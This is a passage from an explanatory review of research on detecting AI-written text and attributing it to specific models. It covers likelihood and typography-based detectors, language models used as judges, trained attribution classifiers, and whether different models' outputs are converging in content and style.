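The choice of training text explains some of the remaining disagreement. A classifier trained on a model with 124 million parameters may learn to rely on crude errors, such as incoherent sentences, that a model with 70 billion parameters rarely makes. Antoun and colleagues detected large models better when they trained on other large models, so part of the original decline came from using the wrong training examples. Those examples probably don't explain all of the decline, because the same downward trend appeared when classifiers were tested on the models they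 were trained on. Sun and colleagues trained on samples from every model they tested, so their classifier did not have this problem. The OpenTuringBench classifiers had to generalise from small models to large ones, but only within model families included in their training data, and the small models were already fluent.

The evidence therefore supports only the claim that larger base models are harder to detect, especially with a classifier trained on much smaller ones. It does not show that larger models are harder to attribute. Different sizes of the same model can be hard to tell apart, but this does not get steadily harder as size increases, and a family's signature largely persists when the number of parameters grows tenfold.

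These experiments stop at about 72 billion parameters, and developers often keep the sizes of the most widely used models secret. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a model's minimum size by asking it to continue passages from scripture, classic literature and other famous texts. A model's parameter count limits how much of these texts it can memorise, so more accurate continuations indicate a larger model. A large size may therefore give an investigator who can question the model another clue to its identity.

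## Is text from newer models harder to tell from human writing?

Release date is another rough measure of capability, and it reflects changes that parameter counts miss, such as new post-training methods. Text from recent models is harder for several well-known detectors to tell from human writing, but only slightly harder for the best current ones, because detectors have also improved and some features of machine text have become more distinctive.

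### How likelihood detectors work

Many detectors use a language model, called the scoring model, to measure how predictable a text is. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares each text with slightly altered copies, as Mireshghallah and colleagues did, but scoring many copies is slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) instead compares each word with the scoring model's alternatives at that point, which makes detection 340 times faster.

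The method relies on models choosing likely words more often than people do. *Glimpse* (2024), which adapts it to commercial models that reveal only some of their probabilities, gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.37 to "Joe", 0.24 to "Biden" and 0.11 to "Donald" after the word "President". The model will usually write one of the likelier words, while a person may well be writing about a different president.

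For each word in a text, Fast-DetectGPT takes the logarithm of the probability that the scoring model gave to it. It then compares the total with the total it would expect if the scoring model had chosen each word itself:

score = (actual log-probability − expected log-probability) / standard deviation

A text that scores above a chosen threshold counts as machine-written.

Suppose that at each of 100 positions, the scoring model gives three possible words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected log-probability is then −0.80 per word, and the standard deviation for the whole text is 7.0. A text's score is the number of standard deviations its total log-probability is above or below the expected total. A writing model that picks the three words 80%, 15% and 5% of the time averages −0.64 per word and scores about 2.3. A person who picks them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time averages −1.12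 and scores about −4.5, so the two are easy to tell apart. A newer model that picks them 55%, 28% and 17% of the time scores about −3.4, which is much closer to the person's score.

Better prose therefore weakens the detector if the writing model uses unexpected words about as often as people do. But the score measures how well a text matches the scoring model's predictions, so a new model with different habits may also score low, even if those habits are nothing like a person's. Sampling settings such as temperature can also affect the score, as Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026) note in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*.

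In its original tests, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.99 when it used the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, and 0.93 when it had to use those of another model. An investigator with a text of unknown origin usually has to use another model.

### Seventeen models from 2022 to 2026

*SurfacePrint* (Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors of this kind still work on recent models. The study collected text from 17 models released between December 2022 and May 2026. The models answered questions from Stack Exchange and Reddit and wrote short stories from Reddit prompts, and the human texts came from the same sites. The study then ran seven existing detectors, all with Llama 3.1 8B as the scoring model.

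Zhang and colleagues also built a detector that uses only a text's typography. It measures 97 features, such as the share of apostrophes that are curly, the use of long dashes, the symbols that mark bold text and bullet points, mathematical notation, and code layout. A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, classifies the text. They trained it on 8,000 human posts and 470 texts from each of the 17 models. Even a single tree with five yes-or-no tests, including whether the text contains bold type or a long dash, had an AUROC of 0.75.

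The table gives the average AUROC for models released in three periods. DNA-DetectLLM is a newer detector that also depends on a scoring model. Log-likelihood, the simplest method, averages the log-probabilities of the words.

| Models released | Log-likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | DNA-DetectLLM | Typography | Typography without whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 to July 2024 (6) | 0.855 | 0.980 | 0.983 | 0.965 | 0.809 |
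| Nov 2024 to Nov 2025 (6) | 0.739 | 0.944 | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0.905 |
| Feb to May 2026 (5) | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.996 | 0.967 |

All three detectors that use a scoring model did worse on text from the newer models. DNA-DetectLLM scored about 0.97 or more on each of the six oldest models, but 0.870 on GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.847 on Google's Gemma 4.

The decline was uneven. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.956 on text from Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest model in the test, and 0.954 on text from the February 2026 model Qwen3.5. Both scores were slightly higher than the 0.953 it scored on text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023. Text from a small version of Gemma 4, with 4.5 billion effective parameters, was the hardest for both Fast-DetectGPT and DNA-DetectLLM to detect. Text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable model, was easier for both. Difficulty was therefore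 only loosely related to release date, and perhaps even less to capability.

Part of the decline may also come from the scoring model. Fast-DetectGPT and DNA-DetectLLM both used Llama 3.1 8B, which dates from July 2024, for scoring, and both did best, or tied for best, on text from that model. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the test with a newer scoring model, so it is unclear how much of the decline is due to the ageing scoring model rather than more humanlike prose.

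The typographic detector instead did better on newer models, with its AUROC rising from 0.902 on the oldest to 0.998 on the newest. Much of the signal was in the use of spaces and line breaks, but when Zhang and colleagues removed these, the AUROC rose even more, from 0.725 to 0.967. They attribute the newer models' typographic pattern mostly to post-training, which teaches chatbots to format their answers.

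This comparison favours the typographic detector, because it was trained on samples from every model in the test, while the other detectors were trained on none of them. The human texts were all forum posts, and the typographic detector might do worse on professionally edited prose, in which curly quotation marks and long dashes are common. The most important limitation is that formatting is, in Zhang and colleagues' words, "trivially editable". They say that a simple clean-up of spaces, punctuation and markup would largely defeat their detector. It is still useful for finding machine text that nobody has tried to disguise.

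### A weaker signal, or a weaker detector?

A detector's falling score does not prove that machine text has become more like human text, as the results on Gemma 4 show. Under the ceiling derived by Sadasivan and colleagues, an AUROC implies a minimum total variation distance (TV) between the human and machine texts. DNA-DetectLLM's AUROC of 0.847 on Gemma 4 implies a TV of at least 0.45, but the typographic detector's 0.990 on the same texts implies at least 0.86. For the oldest model in the test, the best AUROC of any detector was 0.984, which implies a TV of at least 0.82.

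DNA-DetectLLM's signal was therefore weaker on the newer text, but the best available detector's was not. These minimums don't show whether the true distance grew or shrank, but they do show that Gemma 4's formatted answers were not close to human forum posts.

Investigators can improve a detector by training it on newer text. Gromadzki and colleagues added one layer to existing language models and trained only that layer to label each token as human or machine. They tested these detectors on 100 million tokens, half from humans and half from 21 models. The best detector labelled up to 99.6% of the tokens correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the training and test texts came from the same collection, this shows that a detector could learn a strong signal from these texts, but not that it would find that signal in text from a later model.

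An investigator can also replace the detector, for example by giving the text to a current chatbot and asking who wrote it.

### Language models as judges

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, tested how well this works for different generations of model. They used 15 models: two from 2023 and early 2024, five from 2024 and 2025, and eight from 2026. Each wrote 1,000 short texts on the same topics as 1,000 human texts from a public collection. Yuan and colleagues told the models to write continuous prose without headings, lists or Markdown, which removed most of the formatting clues that SurfacePrint uses.

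Each model then judged all the texts as "human" or "machine" and gave a reason. The table gives the judges' average accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine texts, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judges | Text by 2023 to early 2024 models | Text by 2024–25 models | Text by 2026 models | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 51.5% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 13.0% |
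| 2024–25 | 61.8% | 61.9% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 91.5% | 3.6% |

The oldest judges were close to guessing on everything because they labeled most texts as human. They missed more than 80% of the machine texts from every generation of models. The judges from 2024 and 2025 caught more machine texts but also wrongly flagged over a third of the human ones.

On average, the newest judges missed 13.4% of the text from 2026 models, compared with 6.1% of the text from 2024–25 models. Most of this difference came from DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiMo V2.5 Pro, which were each 9 or 10 percentage points less accurate on the newer text. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each lost at most 1.2 points and were still more than 98% accurate.

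Self-recognition does not explain these results. Some judges were better at spotting their own text than text by other models of the same generation, and others were worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge overall, had its lowest accuracy, 94%, on its own writing.

The table also shows that someone who always used current models to judge current text would have seen their accuracy rise from 51.5% to 61.9% and then to 91.5%. The models improved faster at recognising machine text than at passing for human, at least when nobody asked them to disguise their writing.

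### Do readers improve with general capability?

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) traced this improvement across 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model received one text at a time, with no examples, tools or web access, and had to classify both the prose and the ideas as coming from a person or an AI. For example, a story would have AI ideas in human prose if someone retold a model's plot in their own words.

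On a sample of 860 texts, GPT-4o correctly judged whether a human or an AI wrote the prose 55% of the time in 2024. GPT-5.2 reached 75% in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in November 2026. These figures give equal weight to each of the four combinations of human or AI ideas and prose. Among the 61 of 72 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the linear correlation between that score and accuracy in judging both prose and ideas was 0.94.

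Every model in this test was given the same texts, so the differences in accuracy are entirely due to the models. Desai and colleagues suggest that newer models are more accurate partly because they train on a web that contains much more machine-written text. They cite an estimate that AI generated 31% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026. This exposure alone probably doesn't explain such a strong link between accuracy and general capability, but a correlation can't rule it out.

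Desai and colleagues also held the texts fixed in another experiment, this time using only human writing. They asked models to identify who wrote each of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public. Without a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier.

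This partly tests how well the model knows the reviewers. Fable 5.2 named the author of 76% of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar, but of none by people it rated as unfamiliar. Clues in the content, such as the earlier research a reviewer mentions, also help. Still, the result shows how much a more capable model can infer from text that has not changed since 2020. The strongest models can also often name the lab whose model wrote a text.

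### How good are the best detectors?

Desai and colleagues ran ten of the models on a much larger collection of 36,427 texts from 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, or 0.01%. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector trained for the task, also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. The gap between these detection and false-positive rates means that the TV between the human and AI texts in this collection is at least about 0.97.

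The models' training data might have included some of these texts, because the datasets are public. The same concern applies to the human texts that Yuan and colleagues used. Desai and colleagues therefore tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories that appeared after both models' training data ended. The two models had written the prose in half of them. Opus 5.5 judged the prose correctly 98.7% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 96.5%, each less than two points below its accuracy on older fiction. Dates in the texts did not explain the results either. When the researchers changed every year mentioned in 190 texts to 2026, the strongest models changed no more of their verdicts than when they read the same text again.

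A test on 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from November 2026 gave less consistent results. Nobody knew for certain who had written them, so Desai and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of Pangram, which labelled 188 articles as AI-written. Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95% of these, but Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 78%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 21% of the articles that Pangram labelled human, though it had wrongly flagged only about 2% of the human texts in the public datasets. Some of the disagreements may be Pangram's mistakes. Desai and colleagues suggest that others may arise because some articles were written by models newer than the ones judging them.

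The best detectors also did worse on text that a person had drafted and an AI had rewritten or polished. Gemini 4 Carbon detected AI writing in only 81% of these texts. But the datasets count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and the lightest edits in one dataset changed only about 2% of the words. Texts edited that lightly are almost entirely human writing, so even a much better detector would have little to detect.

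## How well can current models be told apart?

Chat models from different developers are easy to tell apart when they answer questions freely and a classifier has trained on thousands of answers from each one. Accuracy falls when the models only edit someone else's text, when several candidates belong to one family, or when the text comes from a model missing from the training data. Published accuracies range from above 99% to below 50%, largely because the tests differ in these ways, so comparing scores across studies is a poor way to tell whether attribution is getting harder.

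### Free answers from known models

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that identified which of five chat models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) had written a text, with 97.1% accuracy. The prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of mostly machine-written conversations. To build the classifier, they fine-tuned (further trained) LLM2Vec, a language model that converts a text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing its wording and meaning. Older embedding models named the right source about 91% of the time. When LLM2Vec chose between only two chat models, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% for ChatGPT and DeepSeek to 99.9% for Gemini and DeepSeek.

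A classifier like this might learn how the models respond to one kind of prompt instead of how they write in general. To check, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart four smaller chat models, versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each classifier on the answers to one of four prompt sets and tested it on the answers to the other three. Accuracy ranged from 88.3% to 99.1%. The lower scores came mainly from harder test sets rather than from the change of prompts. On LmsysChat, a set of real users' conversations, even a classifier trained on that set was right only 91.8% of the time. Across all the test sets, training on a different set lowered accuracy by at most 3.7 percentage points.

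The method needs many examples. With only 10 training texts, the classifier identified the four smaller models correctly 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy levelled off only at about 10,000 texts.

### Comparing older and newer models

The same method later scored higher in the in-distribution test of MAABench, a benchmark that Ko and colleagues built. It chose the right one of five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama) 99.56% of the time, compared with 97.1% in the original experiment. This does not show that models had become easier to tell apart, because the experiments differed in several ways. Ko and colleagues used about 30,000 training texts per family instead of 10,000, and their candidates included Mistral and Llama instead of Grok and DeepSeek. They asked for texts such as news articles and product reviews instead of chat answers. They also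 used the oldest of their four versions from each family, because they were saving the newer ones for a different test.

The choice of candidates alone could explain the difference. Among the four smaller models Sun and colleagues tested, the same method separated Qwen from Mistral with 96.1% accuracy and Gemma from each of the others with 99.9%.

Measuring a trend requires changing only the model versions while keeping the prompts, the classifier and the amount of training data the same. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) did this on a small scale in *Beyond Via*. They took 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and had an older and a newer model from each of four developers polish them. The pairs were GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used two prompts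 and three classifiers, so each comparison has six results, and the table shows their average.

| Candidates | Older versions | Newer versions | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 73.8% | 62.1% | 25% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 85.6% | 82.7% | 50% |
| GPT and Gemini | 89.8% | 90.6% | 50% |
| DeepSeek and Gemini | 72.7% | 82.8% | 50% |
| GPT and Claude | 93.2% | 83.9% | 50% |
| Gemini and Claude | 91.8% | 84.6% | 50% |
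| DeepSeek and Claude | 89.3% | 67.4% | 50% |

Accuracy fell by almost 12 points with all four models as candidates, but the results for pairs show that the decline comes from Claude. On average, accuracy fell by 13 points for the three pairs that include Claude and rose by almost 3 points for the other three. Claude 3 Haiku was the most distinctive of the older models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was not distinctive in the same way. Geng and colleagues suggest that the differences between models are narrowing, but one version change at one developer is weak evidence that models in general are becoming harder to tell apart.

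The newer models may also have edited more lightly. Geng and colleagues found that newer models' abstracts tended to share more words with the originals, which would leave a classifier less of each model's own writing to work with. Accuracy could then fall even if the models' styles had not become more similar.

Better classifiers might also recover some of the lost accuracy. In another test, Geng and colleagues sorted abstracts into seven groups: human writing, three GPT models, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude. Guessing would be right 14% of the time. The three classifiers behind the table were right 56% to 61% of the time, and LLM2Vec was right 72.6% of the time, though it correctly labelled only 58% of Claude's abstracts and 49% of DeepSeek's. The comparison of older and newer versions used only the three weaker classifiers.

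### Why accuracy varies so much

Polishing an abstract leaves a model little freedom, as do the rewriting tasks on which the classifier of Modarres and colleagues did badly. Milder restrictions reduce accuracy less. When Sun and colleagues told the four smaller models to write without lists, bold type or other formatting, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4%.

Length matters mainly when a text is very short. Sun and colleagues cut answers off after a set number of tokens and found that the first token alone identified the chat model about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy improved little beyond 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. When they asked the smaller models for one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy was still 93.0%. Most scientific abstracts are longer than that, so length probably isn't the main reason polished abstracts are hard to attribute.

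Adding candidates also lowers accuracy, but how much depends on how similar the models are. The true source has to beat every rival, so each extra rival adds another chance of a mistake. If the best possible tests for pairs of equally likely models have an average error rate of e, the best classifier for k models has an error rate of at most:

(k − 1) × e

Sun and colleagues told pairs of chat models apart with an average error rate of 1.0%. With five candidates, the formula gives an upper limit of about 4%, and the actual error rate was 2.9%. For the newer models in *Beyond Via*, the average error rate for pairs was 18%. With four candidates, the upper limit is 54%, and the actual error rate was 38%. Adding candidates therefore raises the error rate much more when many pairs are hard to separate than when every pair is easy.

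Models from the same family are especially likely to be similar. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, tested 16 open models from four families: two GPT-OSS models (OpenAI's open-weight line), two from DeepSeek, five from Llama and seven from Qwen. They gave each model an opening with no topic, such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark, and let it continue for up to 4,096 tokens. They left out the chat template, the hidden markers that format text as a conversation, because with it the models often just asked what the user wanted.

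Each model family tended to write about different topics. More than half of GPT-OSS's texts were about programming or mathematics, while Llama wrote more literature and Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions. Kwon and Zou converted the texts into embeddings and trained a simple linear classifier on 80% of them. It identified the right family for 80.4% of the remaining texts, but the right model for only 49.6%.

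Random guessing would name the right model about 6% of the time, so 49.6% is still far above chance. The family score is less impressive than it looks, because seven of the 16 models were from Qwen and always answering "Qwen" would be right about 44% of the time. When the classifier got the family right, it also got the model right about 62% of the time. Most of its mistakes were between models in the same family that differed only in size. For example, the two GPT-OSS models chose almost the same mix of topics.

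These texts could be much longer than an abstract, and the models could write about anything, so short texts and a restrictive task don't explain the low score for exact models. The simple classifier may explain some of it. Unlike Sun and colleagues, Kwon and Zou did not fine-tune their embedding model for attribution, so it may have captured topics better than style. Removing the chat template may also have removed some of the patterns that make chat models recognisable.

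### Naming the developer without training examples

All of these classifiers were trained on samples from every candidate. Desai and colleagues instead asked five current models to name the developer, family and version of the model that wrote a text, without giving them examples, a list of candidates or web access. The texts were 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models that 11 developers released between September 2024 and October 2026. All 34 models wrote from the same prompts, 25 for each kind of text.

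| Judge | Right developer, all texts | Texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Texts from the other eight developers | Right exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

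The three best judges almost always recognised text from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so these developers' models still write in clearly different ways. Opus 5.5 was about 98% accurate on these texts at every length, from under 500 words to over 1,500, and on opinion pieces in seven languages other than English. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did much worse because they answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly every text.

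The best judges also gave similar reasons for their answers. They associated GPT with hedged claims, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with clichés and invented sources. Desai and colleagues checked the differences with Burrows's Delta, which measures how much writers differ in their use of common words. They added features such as punctuation and sentence length. For each kind of text, every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own developer.

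Naming the exact model was much harder, mainly for recent releases. Fable 5.2 named the right model for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The judges usually named an older model from the same developer. A judge that has never seen a new version's name or writing cannot be expected to identify it, so these failures do not show that the new versions lack fingerprints. The classifier in Kwon and Zou's test, by contrast, had thousands of samples from every model and still confused closely related ones.

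Recent models from the other eight developers are much harder to attribute, even to the right developer, than earlier ones. The table shows the results for Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Model | Released | Fable 5.2 names the developer | Opus 5.5 names the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 57% | 3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 93% | 51% |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 77% | 29% |
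| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 87% | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B | July 2025 | 80% | 53% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | April 2026 | 89% | 68% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 1% | 3% |

Across all eight developers, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 51% of texts from models released before July 2026, but only 3% from models released since. It also recognised few texts from older GLM models by the Chinese company Zhipu, so age was not the only factor.

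Although Fable 5.2's knowledge ends in June 2026, it still named the right developer for more than 99% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models released since July, so its cutoff probably doesn't explain the sudden drop. It can't have done this just by guessing familiar names, because it had to choose correctly among the three. More likely, these developers' new models still write like their earlier ones, while Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 do not. The best judges attributed nearly all of Kimi K3's texts to Claude and most of Qwen3.8's to GPT, perhaps because of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

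These mistakes also make the judges' answers less reliable than you would expect from the 98% figure. Fable 5.2 recognised all 300 of OpenAI's texts, but it attributed 776 texts to OpenAI, so those attributions were right only 39% of the time. When it named one of the eight smaller developers, it was right 79% of the time. The 39% depends heavily on the mix of texts, because 21 of the 34 models came from those eight developers. If OpenAI's models had written 60% of the texts and the eight developers' models only 10%, attributions to OpenAI would be right about 95% of the time at the same rate of mistakes.

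## Are different models coming to write alike?

Several studies report that language models are becoming more alike. There is good evidence that different models give answers with similar content, and some evidence that this similarity has increased since 2023. The evidence that their styles are converging is much weaker, and on many measures of style they seem to be moving apart. The usual term for similarity of outputs, homogeneity, covers both similarity between models, which makes them harder to tell apart, and similarity among one model's own answers, which makes that model easier to recognise.

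### Similar answers to open questions

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for convergence. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as to write a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They compared the answers' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for texts with the same embedding.

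For the 25 models the paper discusses in most detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Some answers from different models shared whole phrases. For example, when asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

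Randomly paired answers had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests, so they are a poor baseline for two answers to the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, pairing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In the original data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence is therefore real, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

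Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each request, picked out the 50 most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight, compared with the one expected if the models' answers were completely separate. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if answers carried no trace of their source, each model would have an 87.5% chance of appearing among the 50, so about 22 models would appear. Even the most similar answers therefore came from fewer models than they would if the models were interchangeable.

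*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for single words and counted exact matches, so it didn't need embeddings. It put 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When the models could pick any word, 46% of their answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. When models didn't give the most common answer, they often agreed on the second choice. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

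People's answers vary more than the models' do. For 20 of the categories, Parikh had data on the first example American students gave when asked to list several. On average, the most common answer made up 36% of the students' answers, compared with 69% of the models'. Only 31% of the students named oak first. Such shared preferences may help detect model-written text, but not attribute it to a particular model.

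### Is the similarity growing?

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend across 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models answered the same 100 requests that Jiang and colleagues used and took the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Patel and colleagues used cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) to compare models that different companies released around the same time.

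The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the creativity test, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the open-ended requests. The distance also fell in all 1,000 repeats of the analysis, each of which used one randomly chosen model per family in each period to check that the result did not depend on a few models.

However, each model answered each prompt only once, so these distances mix two things. For cosine distance, the average distance between the answers of models A and B is

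D(A,B) = (D(A,A) + D(B,B))/2 + gap

where D(A,A) and D(B,B) are the average distances between repeated answers from the same model, and the gap depends only on how far apart the two models' average embeddings are. Suppose that the distance within each model falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.08. The distance between the models' answers then falls from 0.35 to 0.28, although the models have probably become easier to tell apart. Patel and colleagues' results show that users now get more similar answers from different companies' models. They don't show whether the models' typical answers moved closer together or each model simply became more repetitive.

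The trend in Parikh's census is less clear. Parikh scored each model, in bits, by how surprising its answers were given the answers of all the others. Each additional bit means the model's answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models' answers. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

Across six developers' models, later releases tended to give more conventional answers, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and surprisal. But when Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large with large, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, while several of the fifth-generation Claude models became less so. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

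### Measuring form as well as content

Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and, separately, in form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings for meaning but only 0.14 with those for form, too weak to distinguish from chance. Schaeffer and colleagues' data suggest the same limitation. When the requests differed, embedding similarity averaged 0.111 for two answers from the same model and 0.109 for two answers from different models. Embedding similarity alone is therefore almost useless for telling whether the same model wrote two texts on different subjects.

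Qiu and colleagues instead used 25 measures, including embedding similarity, shared wording, vocabulary, grammar, length, formatting, and stock phrases at the start and end of an answer. They applied them to at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts. For every measure, they calculated three average distances: between answers from the same model to the same prompt (D_intra), between answers from different models to the same prompt (D_inter), and between answers drawn at random from all prompts and models (D_random). They combined these into a normalised similarity:

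N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

N is 1 if answers from different models are as close together as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings,

N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) ≈ 0.91

so by this measure the models look almost interchangeable. For opening phrases,

N = (0.357 − 0.324) / (0.357 − 0.068) ≈ 0.11

so the models look almost unrelated. The table shows these two measures and six others, with the ratio of D_inter to D_intra in the last column.

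| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| Sentence-by-sentence content | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.70 | 2.2 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.43 | 3.1 |
| Shared wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 | 1.1 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.24 | 5.1 |
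| Opening phrases | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 4.8 |
| Closing phrases | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.10 | 3.0 |

N can be low even when models are hard to tell apart. With 18 models, about 17 in 18 random pairs come from different models. If a habit hardly depends on the prompt, which may be true of closing phrases, random pairs will be about as far apart as answers from different models to the same prompt. N will then be close to 0 whether the models differ a lot or only slightly. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are a weaker reference point for such measures, and use N only to rank measures.

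The ratio is a better rough guide for attribution because it compares the differences between models with the variation within each one. Opening phrases and headings are distinctive by this measure too. In shared wording, answers from different models are only 12% further apart than answers from the same model, even though shared wording looks distinctive by N. The gap is small because even a single model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

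### More like themselves, less like one another

Qiu and colleagues measured change over time using one model per year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five open-weight families: Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM, IBM's Granite, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Distances within a model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of them. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them. On most measures that changed, models became more consistent but also more different from one another.

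The embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, in line with what Patel and colleagues found. But when Qiu and colleagues used the same embedding model to match answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%. The answers had become more alike in overall subject but differed more in their specific points. Some formatting habits also converged, and the distance for the use of lists fell by 39.8%. The distance increased most for closing phrases (169.0%), opening phrases (85.1%) and variety of vocabulary (78.0%).

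These results are modest evidence about models in general. Five families give just ten pairs of models in each year, so one unusual release could have a large effect. Qiu and colleagues tested significance by resampling the prompts, not the models, which shows that the changes would probably reappear with other prompts of the same kind, but not that they would appear in other families. The models also differed in size from year to year, and the comparison included none of the large commercial models that most people use. Patel and colleagues covered far more models, but only with embeddings and one answer per prompt. Nobody has yet applied measures of form to that many models.

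### Why similar content need not prevent attribution

Mosteller and Wallace could tell Hamilton's writing from Madison's even though both were arguing for the same constitution. Likewise, two models that both compare time to a river can differ in how long they make the comparison, whether they put a heading above it, and how they end. Convergence in content removes some evidence, because an investigator can no longer rely on the subjects or ideas a model tends to choose. The evidence from style remains, and it is often more useful when someone else chose the subject of the text.

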